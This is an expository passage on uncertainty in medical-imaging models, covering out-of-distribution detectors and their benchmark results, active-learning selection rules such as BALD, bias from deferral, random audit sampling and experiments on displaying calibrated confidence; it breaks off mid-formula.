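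Lowering every score is not a safe fix either. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that ordinary classifiers tend to become overconfident on shifted data, but models such as CLIP, which match images to written labels, start out with scores that are too low. In radiology, the systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that sensitivity usually fell only modestly at new sites, while specificity and calibration often got worse.

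### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a common type of neural network that divides all possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. If we multiply an input x by a larger and larger number t, it eventually stays in one region. There the network's raw numbers for the possible answers are

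f(tx) = tVx + a,

where V and a are fixed. The gap between the two highest numbers then almost always grows in proportion to t. With two possible answers, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, so confidence rises with distance from the training data when it should fall.

Developers can counter this overconfidence during training. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence far from the data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability comes to dominate there. But the mathematical result has limited relevance to scans. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixel brightness has a fixed range, so confidence on images cannot become arbitrarily high in this way.

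An unfamiliar tumour may also look much like the familiar ones. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate them from anything else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes the same danger in models that identify tumours from chemical marks on their DNA. A tumour type missing from the reference data can, in rare cases, receive a high-confidence diagnosis.

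### When to answer, defer or reject

The right response depends on why the input is unfamiliar:

| Situation | Can the model's answer be right? | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or hospital | Yes | Answer with caution |
| Disease absent from training | No | Defer to a specialist |
| Not a valid scan | No | Reject it and ask for a new one |

A model may remain accurate on images from a new scanner, so rejecting all of its answers would be wasteful. The hospital can have specialists confirm each answer until a check on local cases shows whether the model's confidence scores are still calibrated. If a patient's disease was absent from the training data, every diagnosis the model can give is wrong, and any confidence above zero is too high. Recalibration cannot add the missing diagnosis. If someone uploads a photograph or a scan of the wrong organ, neither the model nor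 a specialist can make the diagnosis from it.

Most detectors return a single number that does not distinguish these situations, so a hospital needs separate checks. Image files normally record the scanner's make and model, which makes new equipment easy to spot. Grossly invalid inputs are also fairly easy to spot. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in telling 50 brain MRI images from 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. The test did not include brain CT, ultrasound or corrupted MRI slices, which are harder to recognise and more likely to turn up in a hospital.

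### Four ways to detect unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, flags an input if the model's maximum output probability is below a cut-off. It needs no extra training, but it misses every unfamiliar input that the model classifies confidently.

The energy score uses the same raw numbers z_k that temperature scaling adjusts:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

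A high energy score marks an input as unfamiliar. The score reflects the overall size of the model's raw numbers, which the probabilities do not. Suppose one scan has raw numbers of 8 and 4, and another has 3 and −1. Both gaps are 4, so the model gives each scan 98% confidence. Their energies are about −8 and −3, so a cut-off of −5 would flag only the second scan.

A third approach measures distance in feature space. Features are the numbers that a network computes from an image just before its final layer. The usual version, Mahalanobis distance, works as follows:

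1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Calculate the average features μ_c for each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes.
3. For a new image with features e(x), find the distance to the nearest class average:

D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

4. Flag the image if the distance is above a cut-off.

The matrix gives unusual differences more weight. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An image 10 away from the average on the first feature has a D of 1, but an image only 5 away on the second has a D of 25.

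The fourth approach uses disagreement among several networks. A common measure is mutual information, which is the entropy (uncertainty) of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two networks both give cancer a 50% probability, their disagreement is zero and the scan may simply be ambiguous. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is again 50%, but the disagreement is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. The reasoning, as *probly* (2026) explains, is that uncertainty due to lack of knowledge should be higher on data from a source the model has never seen.

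### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. They may also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its cut-off is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

Neither figure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 scans are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar scans and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones would flag, on average, 9.5 of the 10 and 49.5 of the other 990, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. If 100 of the scans were unfamiliar, 95 of 140 flags would be correct, or 68%. When 1% of scans are unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half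 of the flags to be correct.

Flagging can still be acceptable when few of the flagged scans are actually unfamiliar. In the earlier cost example, sending a scan to a specialist cost 10 units, including the specialist's own errors, and a wrong answer cost 100. Sending all 59 flagged scans to a specialist would cost 590 units. Leaving only the 9.5 unfamiliar ones to the model would cost 950 if it got them all wrong.

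A new scanner is easier to notice than a single odd scan because it affects many cases at once. Suppose a detector flags 5% of scans from the old machine and 35% from the new one. It would miss most of the new machine's scans, but on a day with 100 scans the number of flags would rise from about 5 to about 35.

Many papers report a mirror-image measure called FPR@95. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the cut-off is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. An FPR@95 of 65% means the detector misses 65% of unfamiliar inputs at that cut-off. In the hospital with 10 unfamiliar scans, such a detector would flag 53 scans, 3 or 4 of them unfamiliar.

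### Results on medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. The underlying models identified dividing cells in tissue slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI. The main comparison used unfamiliar images close to the training data, such as slides of other cancers, videos with different instruments, and brain scans showing strokes or large tumours. The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors, and their average FPR@95:

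| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgery videos | Brain scans | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 92% |
| Energy score | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 92% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 51% |
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 12% |

The maximum probability and the energy score were close to useless for flagging these images, and sometimes worse than chance. When the surgery model answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore flag the familiar images first.

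The detector in the last row separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly when the cell type, species, scanner and institution all differed from the training data, but its performance dropped significantly when only the cell type differed. It combines distances from many layers of the network, using weights fitted to examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The early layers respond to edges and colours, which change with the equipment. The detector therefore seems better at recognising new equipment than new disease, although hospitals most need the warning when a new disease appears on a familiar scanner.

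A detector can miss even a visible change if the change has little to do with the model's task. Surgical smoke often appeared in parts of the image without instruments, and Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the instrument classifier barely represented the smoke. The best detector had an AUROC of only 0.65 for smoky images from the same kind of operation.

The ranking of detectors also differed from the one for everyday photographs, where methods based on probabilities did better, so a hospital cannot choose a detector from general benchmarks. A detector that is good at flagging unfamiliar inputs also does not necessarily catch the model's mistakes on familiar ones. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al.) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none of the advanced scores consistently beat the maximum probability at finding errors on familiar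 images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing both abilities together, since a system in use receives both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Near misses in everyday photographs

Tests with everyday photographs show how much the results depend on the choice of unfamiliar images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and found 655 that belong to none of the categories. One shows a small striped fish that the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray. These pictures are difficult because people had already mistaken them for familiar categories.

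For one strong classifier, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best of 21 detectors let through only 1.2% of an easy set of plant photographs. The best detector let through 16.9% of an earlier set of carefully checked images and 65.0% of the 655 new images. Across eight classifiers, no detector let through less than 64.4% of the new images. Although the sample is small, the margin of error is less than 4 percentage points.

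Rozumnyi and colleagues did better with models that match images to text by giving them more names to compare each image with. They asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet category and flagged images that matched those names better than the ImageNet ones. At best, this let through about 51% of unfamiliar images. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the same model let through only 6%. The model could tell the objects apart, but the detector lacked the right names to compare them with.

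A hospital could try the same approach with a list of rare tumours, but it may not work on medical scans. *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones on its images of almonds, and that standard CLIP classified only 20% of the familiar images correctly. It concludes that such models cannot be a universal solution for specialised images.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

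Li and colleagues argue that these failures follow from what the detectors measure. The maximum probability shows whether the model is unsure which of its known answers to give, and distance in feature space shows whether the features are unusual. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different source, so refining these measurements cannot remove all the errors.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that separate cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54. To find the limit for larger networks, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with this advantage, the classifier using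 the largest network's features fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of images.

Useful features may also be hard to find among irrelevant ones. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated a given set of unfamiliar inputs raised AUROC on that set by over 10 points on average. But in one network, directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer needs to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing them.

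A model of the familiar data alone has a similar problem. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for familiar scans and 2 for unfamiliar ones. Values of −2 and +2 are equally unusual for a familiar scan. But if both kinds of scan are equally common, a scan measuring +2 is about 7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while one measuring −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the measurement is distributed among unfamiliar scans.

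Li and colleagues also reject disagreement among networks as a general solution, because with unlimited training data the networks would come to agree, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. This objection is weaker in medicine, where training data are often scarce. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that ensembles detected unfamiliar inputs best in its tests on outlining structures in images. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images more reliably than two other measures of disagreement, but warned that this may depend on the kind of shift. Both results compare methods, and the best method can still miss many unfamiliar inputs.

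Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to the argument and calls his findings complementary. He traced one apparent failure to a faulty test, in which the supposedly unfamiliar class of documents was in the training data. Removing that class and retraining raised the detector's AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91, so some poor results reflect badly built benchmarks. But in 19 corrected tests, a classifier trained with labelled examples of the unfamiliar class still found a signal that detectors without such examples could not fully recover, much as Li and colleagues describe. This is the work of a single independent researcher.

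*MOOD* (2026) found both kinds of failure in models that predict the properties of materials. In two of its five tasks, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.60, about 0.08 above the average detector. In the other three, it did no better than chance, so the features it used seemed to contain no signal. Better detectors might help in the first two tasks, but the other three need different features.

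Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a model should flag a change in its inputs or stay accurate despite it. For a new scanner, staying accurate is often the better goal, and training for detection can reduce that accuracy. When they trained a network to be uncertain on a collection of unrelated images, it became better at detecting most new categories, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10%. Gutbrod and colleagues put more weight on detecting new scanners, because hospitals often lack the data to make a model robust to them.

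The most direct way to handle new diseases is to train the model with an extra "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A hospital that collects scans of rare tumours for such a class can expect the model to flag those tumours and similar ones. The hospital would still need specialists to read a random sample of the scans the model accepts, to find types of tumour missing from the class.

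## Choosing which examples people should label

A model needs labelled examples to learn to recognise a rare tumour or interpret images from a new scanner, and specialists have little time to label them. A hospital with 50,000 unlabelled scans in its archive might be able to get only 500 labelled. Active learning uses the model's uncertainty to choose which 500, in the hope that the model will learn as much from them as from a much larger random sample.

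### The active-learning loop

1. Specialists label a small starting set, say 100 scans, and the developers train a model on it.
2. The model scores every scan in the pool, which is the set of scans still without labels.
3. A selection rule picks a batch, say the 100 scans with the most uncertain scores.
4. Specialists label the batch.
5. The developers add the new labels to the training set, retrain the model and return to step 2 until the money runs out.

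The simplest selection rules need only one model's probabilities. Least confidence picks the scan whose likeliest diagnosis has the lowest probability. Margin picks the scan with the smallest gap between the two likeliest diagnoses. Entropy picks the scan with the highest value of

H = −Σ p_y log₂ p_y,

where p_y is the probability of diagnosis y. The result is in bits. It is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all diagnoses are equally likely. With three possible diagnoses, each rule can pick a different scan:

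| Scan | Probabilities | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% | 0 points | 1.00 bits |
| B | 45%, 43%, 12% | 45% | 2 points | 1.41 bits |
| C | 48%, 26%, 26% | 48% | 22 points | 1.52 bits |

Margin sampling selects scan A, least-confidence sampling selects B, and entropy sampling selects C. With only two possible diagnoses, all three rules would rank the scans identically, because each would depend only on how far the probability is from 50%.

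### Entropy and BALD

None of these rules can tell whether a scan is ambiguous or the model simply has more to learn about it. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced a rule that can, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It needs several models, such as an ensemble or one network run repeatedly with random parts switched off:

BALD(x) = H[average of the models' predictions] − average of H[each model's prediction].

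This is the mutual information that some detectors of unfamiliar inputs use. In active learning, it is the number of bits that a label is expected to reveal about which model is right. Suppose two models estimate the probability of cancer on two scans:

| Scan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average prediction | Average of the two entropies | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
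| Disputed | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The average prediction is 50% for both scans, so the entropy rule ranks them equally. But a label for the disputed scan is more useful. Both models gave the blurred scan the same probability of being malignant, so a specialist's label for it doesn't help choose between them. If she calls the disputed scan malignant, model 2 must be wrong. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used BALD to choose galaxy images for labelling, describes the pattern BALD selects for as confident disagreement.

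*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD selects examples that are informative about the model, without considering which cases the model will have to predict. If the archive contains many children's scans and the hospital will use the model only for adults, BALD may use the labelling budget to resolve disagreements about children, which may not help the hospital.

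### When calibration matters

Active learning ranks examples for labelling, so calibration matters mainly when it changes the ranking. With one model and two diagnoses, temperature scaling never changes the ranking, so every selection rule picks the same batch as before scaling. Calibration would still matter if the hospital labelled every scan below a fixed confidence.

With three or more diagnoses, temperature scaling can occasionally reorder the scans, as in the example from Rabanser and Papernot. Developers can avoid this by ranking scans by the gap between the two highest raw numbers instead of by the probabilities. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that temperature scaling does not change this ranking, since it divides every gap by the same constant.

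With several models, correcting overconfidence can change the order in which scans are labelled, even when there are only two diagnoses. Suppose one model gives scan D an 85% probability of cancer and another gives it 15%, while for scan E they give 50% and 99.9%. BALD is 0.39 bits for D and 0.31 for E, so D goes to the specialist first. If both models are overconfident and a temperature of 2 corrects them, the probabilities become 70% and 30% for D, and 50% and 97% for E. Much of the apparent disagreement about D came from overconfidence, so its BALD falls to 0.12 bits. BALD for E falls only to 0.24 bits, so E now goes first.

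*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) introduces CUSAL, which selects the unlabelled images with the largest estimated calibration errors and breaks ties by low confidence. It estimates the error for each image from labelled images with similar predicted probabilities. If the model gives an image an 80% probability of being a shirt, but only half of the similar labelled images were shirts, the estimated error is about 30 percentage points. An earlier method, *CALICO* (2024), calibrated the model during training and then selected examples by least confidence.

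They tested it on standard collections of everyday images. These are the results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, after 100 rounds of labelling, averaged over ten runs:

| Selection rule | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.9% | 20.0 points |
| Least confidence | 79.6% | 18.8 points |
| BALD | 80.8% | 17.5 points |
| CUSAL | 81.9% | 16.5 points |

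After 50 rounds, CUSAL had reached 78.7% accuracy, slightly better than random selection after 100, so it needed about half as many new labels to do as well. BALD was close behind, with 77.7% after 50 rounds. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection, CUSAL only matched the most accurate alternative. Its models were still badly calibrated at the end, with a calibration error of 26 points on CIFAR-10.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of calibration on selection. In one test, Bui and colleagues miscalibrated the least-confidence rule by multiplying each image's raw scores by a different random amount, and accuracy fell. But this also changes how the images rank, which ordinary overconfidence doesn't necessarily do. In another test, they applied temperature scaling after every round, and accuracy was again much lower. But they held back 20% of the labels to fit the temperature, so the model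 had fewer to learn from.

*Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) comes close to making the missing comparison. It tested several ways of retraining a text classifier between rounds, and the resulting classifiers differed in calibration. After temperature scaling at the end, every version trained on all the accumulated labels had a calibration error of 2.5 to 3 points. The experiment did not test scaling before each selection, which might have led to better choices but would have required a new temperature in every round.

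Fitting a temperature is also risky when labels are few. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model makes no errors on the calibration cases, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every confidence score into 100%. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of making no errors on 20 calibration scans. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, so that scaling can never raise confidence.

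### Labels saved on medical scans

The largest test of active learning on 3D medical scans found much less benefit than the tests on pictures of clothing. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) trained more than 7,500 networks to outline structures in scans of the abdomen, kidneys, heart and hippocampus. Outlining a whole 3D scan takes a long time, so the selection rules chose small blocks within the scans. For each of the four datasets, the researchers tested three limits on the number of labeled blocks, ranging from 100 to 2,500, and reached each limit over five rounds. The datasets already had expert outlines, so the researchers simulated labeling by revealing the outlines only for the blocks a rule selected.

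They compared five uncertainty rules, including entropy and BALD, with plain random selection and an improved random rule. Most of a scan is background, so plain random selection wastes many blocks on it. The improved rule places two-thirds of its blocks on a randomly chosen structure or its border. This imitates a person glancing at a scan to find the kidney, which is quicker than outlining it.

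All five uncertainty rules usually did better than plain random selection, but none reliably beat the improved version of random selection. Only entropy beat it slightly more often than it lost. Even the advantage over plain random selection may not save labelling work, because the uncertainty rules chose blocks with more organ and tumour in them, and outlining those takes longer than confirming that a block is empty. Entropy, the most accurate of the five overall, probably required the most outlining.

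The results also varied between datasets. On the kidney scans, networks trained with the improved random rule learned a lot about kidneys but too little about the rest of the body, so they reported kidney where there was none. The uncertainty rules selected those areas for labeling and did better. On the abdominal scans, which had 15 organs to outline, both random rules that targeted organs did better than the uncertainty rules. The uncertainty rules kept selecting the same organs, and some networks never learned to find the adrenal glands.

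Uncertainty rules did worst with the smallest budgets, for two reasons. First, a model trained on very few labels produces poor uncertainty scores, so using them to choose examples can be worse than choosing at random (the cold-start problem). Second, the chosen examples were redundant. If a model's uncertainty is high for one part of a kidney border, it will be high for similar blocks too, and labeling the top 40 blocks may improve the model little more than labeling only the first. BALD's original form avoids redundancy by selecting one example at a time and retraining after each. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that deep networks take too long to retrain this often, so in practice developers label all the top-ranked examples at once.

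In nnActive, smaller batches gave similar or better results but required more rounds of training. Adding random noise to the scores helped with small budgets because it spread out the choices, and the rules with noise never did significantly worse than plain random selection. With larger budgets, the noise hurt the results.

In *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, the same group (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026) used these findings to design a new rule, ClaSP PE. It starts from entropy and makes two changes. It splits two-thirds of the blocks equally among the structures the model predicts, so that small organs are not underrepresented. It also adds noise that is strong in the first round and fades later.

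Across 24 combinations of dataset, budget and block size, ClaSP PE was the only uncertainty rule whose average result beat the improved random rules. But it lost to the strongest random rule in roughly 20% of comparisons, almost all on the abdominal scans with small budgets. A budget of 200 blocks for 15 organs provides fewer than 14 blocks per organ on average. Longer training improved ClaSP PE's results against the strongest random rule on these scans. After 200 passes of training, it lost 60% of comparisons and won none, while after 500 passes it lost 32% and won 20%.

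Tuning a rule on four datasets can make it look better than it is, so the researchers fixed all the settings in advance and tried ClaSP PE on four new ones. It never did significantly worse than either random rule and did significantly better in over half of the comparisons. The table gives the final Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, for three of the datasets:

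| Structures | Plain random | Improved random | ClaSP PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 58.2 | 45.1 | 68.6 |
| Liver and liver tumours | 52.4 | 50.1 | 65.8 |
| 16 abdominal organs | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.4 |

The gain was large for tumours and negligible for organs, and the improved random rule did worse than the plain one on both tumour datasets. A hospital cannot easily tell in advance which pattern its scans will follow, because comparing two selection rules means labelling two sets of scans, which defeats the purpose of active learning. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. A rule therefore needs evidence from many datasets before a hospital adopts it.

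### Examples that no label can help with

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) note in *Mind Your Outliers!* that active learning had already cut the number of labelled examples needed by a factor of ten on simpler tasks, such as sorting documents by topic and recognising objects. They tested eight active learning methods on a harder task, answering questions about photographs, with five models and four datasets. None of the methods beat random selection, even when half of the pool was already labelled at the start.

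To find out why, they trained a model on the full data and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout. The researchers read a sample of 100 of these, all of which fell into a few groups. Some required reading text in the image or knowing facts that the image did not show. Others had several correct answers, as when the question was "What is on the shelf?" and the shelf held many things.

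The selection rules chose these questions because the models' confidence on them was always low, and selected most of the easier ones only after few of these were left. BALD was no better, because the models' predictions on these questions also disagreed. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the pool that looked hardest to learn from, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. This explains the problem more than it solves it, since identifying the unlearnable questions required labels for the entire pool.

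The equivalent in a hospital is a scan on which experts cannot agree. Its label will be partly a guess, and the model will remain unsure about similar scans after training on it, so the rule will keep selecting them. Giving specialists a "cannot tell" option would at least reveal the problem. If they choose it for 30 of the first 100 scans, the developers can exclude similar scans from the next batch or collect another measurement that settles the diagnosis.

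### Recent results with language models

Language models have already learned a great deal from general text, so choosing examples carefully may add less. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on preference training, in which a model produces several responses to a prompt and learns from labels that say which is better. The active rule chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, and then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in quality implied by the model.

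The active rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random in tests on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help with the small model Gemma-2B. Random selection sometimes made that model much worse at general tasks, by an average of 10 to 12 points under two of the judges, while the active rule left its performance almost unchanged. The study tested only one active rule and took all its preference labels from other models, so it doesn't show how well active selection would work with human labellers or much larger models.

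*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting hate speech on TikTok. Entropy was the best of four selection rules in most comparisons, but its lead over random selection was small, and no rule beat random selection reliably. Cheap labels made a bigger difference. Three of the four classifiers did best when trained on 25,000 examples labelled by a language model, at about a tenth of the cost of human labels. This worked for hate speech, where a language model can read the same text as a human labeller, but a hospital may have no cheap labeller it could trust for a rare tumour.

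Active learning has reduced labelling in some studies. In *ATGen* (2025), a model trained to answer trivia questions did as well with labels for 4% of the dataset, chosen by active learning, as with labels for a random sample of over 12%. Active selection can also reduce the number of test labels needed to choose between finished models. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) choose questions on which the models' responses differ in informative ways, since a question that every model answers identically doesn't help distinguish them. In the most favourable setting across 23 datasets, this method identified the best model with 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative.

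### A labelled set too skewed to measure calibration

After several rounds of active learning, the hospital has 500 labelled scans that are much harder than the archive as a whole. They may be good for training, but they give a misleading picture of how reliable the model is.

Suppose the current model gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 scans in the archive. It is right on 95% of the 900 easy ones and 60% of the 100 hard ones, or 91.5% overall, so its confidence is about right. Earlier versions of the model gave the hard scans low confidence, so the specialists have labelled 80 of those and only 20 of the easy ones. The current model is right on 67% of the labelled scans. The hospital would conclude that the model is badly overconfident, and recalibrating on these labels would make its confidence scores far too low.

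In practice the error may go the other way, because the model has trained on the labelled scans and may get nearly all of them right. Either way, the hospital needs labels for some scans that the selection rule did not choose and the model has not trained on. It could set aside 100 of its 500 labels for a random sample of the archive. The model would then learn from fewer scans, the same drawback that Bui and colleagues accepted when they used temperature scaling.

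### How deferral skews the labels

When a hospital defers cases by confidence, specialists read only the scans on which the model is unsure, so only those scans get new labels. If the hospital retrains the model on them, deferral has selected the new training examples, with the same bias towards difficult and ambiguous scans, even if the hospital never intended to do active learning.

Rare conditions are one source of the skew, because systems defer them more often. When 3% of all images in Pesenti and colleagues' chest X-ray test showed a collapsed lung, 11% to 14% of the deferred images did. A model retrained only on the deferred images would learn that a collapsed lung is about four times as common as it is. In other datasets, Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class from the training data, and the retrained systems deferred more cases of that class.

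Retraining can also entrench the mistakes of the first deferral rule. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) studies systems whose only labels come from the experts they defer to. If the initial rule is biased, the labels it collects are biased too, and the bias can pass to the next model and rule. For example, if the model is confidently wrong about tumours in younger women, it never defers their scans, so it doesn't get the labels that would correct it.

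Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It can arise even without a model, because a decision often determines whether anyone learns the truth. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a bank, which can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase go through. In the ovarian example, surgeons get a tissue diagnosis only for the women they operate on. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the usual deferral methods cannot handle this problem because they depend on the accuracy of both the model and the person, and nobody can measure either for cases without labels.

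### The random audit sample

A hospital can repair much of the skew by having specialists also read a random sample of the scans the model decided. In the local check, the model got 140 of its 200 least confident scans right. Suppose the hospital defers those 200 and audits 5% of the other 800:

| Scans | Total | Read by specialists | Model right among these | Each reading stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
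| Deferred | 200 | 200 | 140 | 1 scan |
| Decided by the model | 800 | 40 | 32 | 20 scans |

The estimated number of right answers is 140 × 1 + 32 × 20 = 780, for an accuracy of 78%, close to the true 79%. The deferred scans alone would have given 70%. Adding the audited scans without weights would have given 172 out of 240, or 72%, which is still too low because most of those 240 scans were deferred.

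Forty scans are too few for a firm conclusion, because an observed accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. If the hospital continues the audit until it has 400 readings, the margin falls to about 4 points, and it can begin to check calibration separately at different confidence levels. Continuing the audit also reveals changes that may not show up in the deferred scans, such as a new scanner making the model's confident answers less accurate.

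The hospital could instead audit the least confident of the accepted scans. This would find more errors to correct, but it cannot show how often the model is wrong when it is confident. That error rate is what the hospital most needs to know about the scans that nobody reads. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes low confidence as one basis for choosing which of a language model's labels people should check, alongside random sampling and a trained predictor of errors.

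The audit can favour some scans as long as every scan has a known chance of selection and the analysis weights the results accordingly. The best allocation, called Neyman allocation, samples each group at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its results. If the model is right on about 75% of one group and 98% of another, the hospital should sample the first group at about three times the rate of the second. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applied this idea to tests of language models and, with 70 labels, reduced the squared error of the estimate by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. The hospital has to guess the accuracies before it starts, so it should sample every group at a rate above zero.

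The audit readings also show how accurate the specialists are on scans that the model normally decides. Developers need this information to train a deferral rule, and they cannot get it from deferred cases. They can also use the audited cases to refit a temperature, as long as they keep those cases out of the training set.

Specialists also make mistakes. If they get 8% of scans wrong and the audit treats their readings as correct, it will count some of the model's right answers as errors and miss the mistakes that the model and the specialist share. Specialists should read audited scans without seeing the model's answer, because otherwise they may simply agree with it. When both consider a woman's tumour benign, the only further check is to follow her for long enough to see whether she turns out to have cancer.

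## Showing confidence to people: experiments that varied calibration

When a hospital shows a specialist the model's answer as advice, it wants her to agree if the model is right and overrule it if the model is wrong. A confidence score should help her choose. If she is 70% sure that a tumour is benign, she has reason to change her mind when the model answers "malignant, 90%", but not when it answers "malignant, 60%". This comparison only works if the model's scores are accurate, so calibrated scores should lead to better decisions than miscalibrated ones. Most experiments testing this used volunteers without medical training.

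### Better-adjusted trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in old US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation. Half the workers also saw how often the model was right about similar people, as a number out of 10. The researchers had checked that these numbers matched the model's real accuracy. They also trained the workers to do about as well as the model, and paid them for correct answers.

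Seeing the model's confidence helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right. This held even for workers who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that better-adjusted trust is not enough to improve decisions, which may also depend on whether people have knowledge that makes up for the model's errors.

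Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 low-confidence cases right. A person who notices the low confidence and uses her own judgement gains nothing if she also gets 60 right. In the census task, the workers and the model had nearly the same information. Some workers also knew marital status, but this gave them little advantage, since leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

### An experiment in which exaggeration helped

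If people follow good advice too rarely, a model that overstates its confidence might help them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising US cities in photographs, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then adjust their response. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated.

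In the first round of data, people moved their marker only about half of the time. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict when people would move it and how far. They then used this network to find the distortion of the advice that should make the final answers most accurate. The distortion had the form

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)(α|A| + β))),

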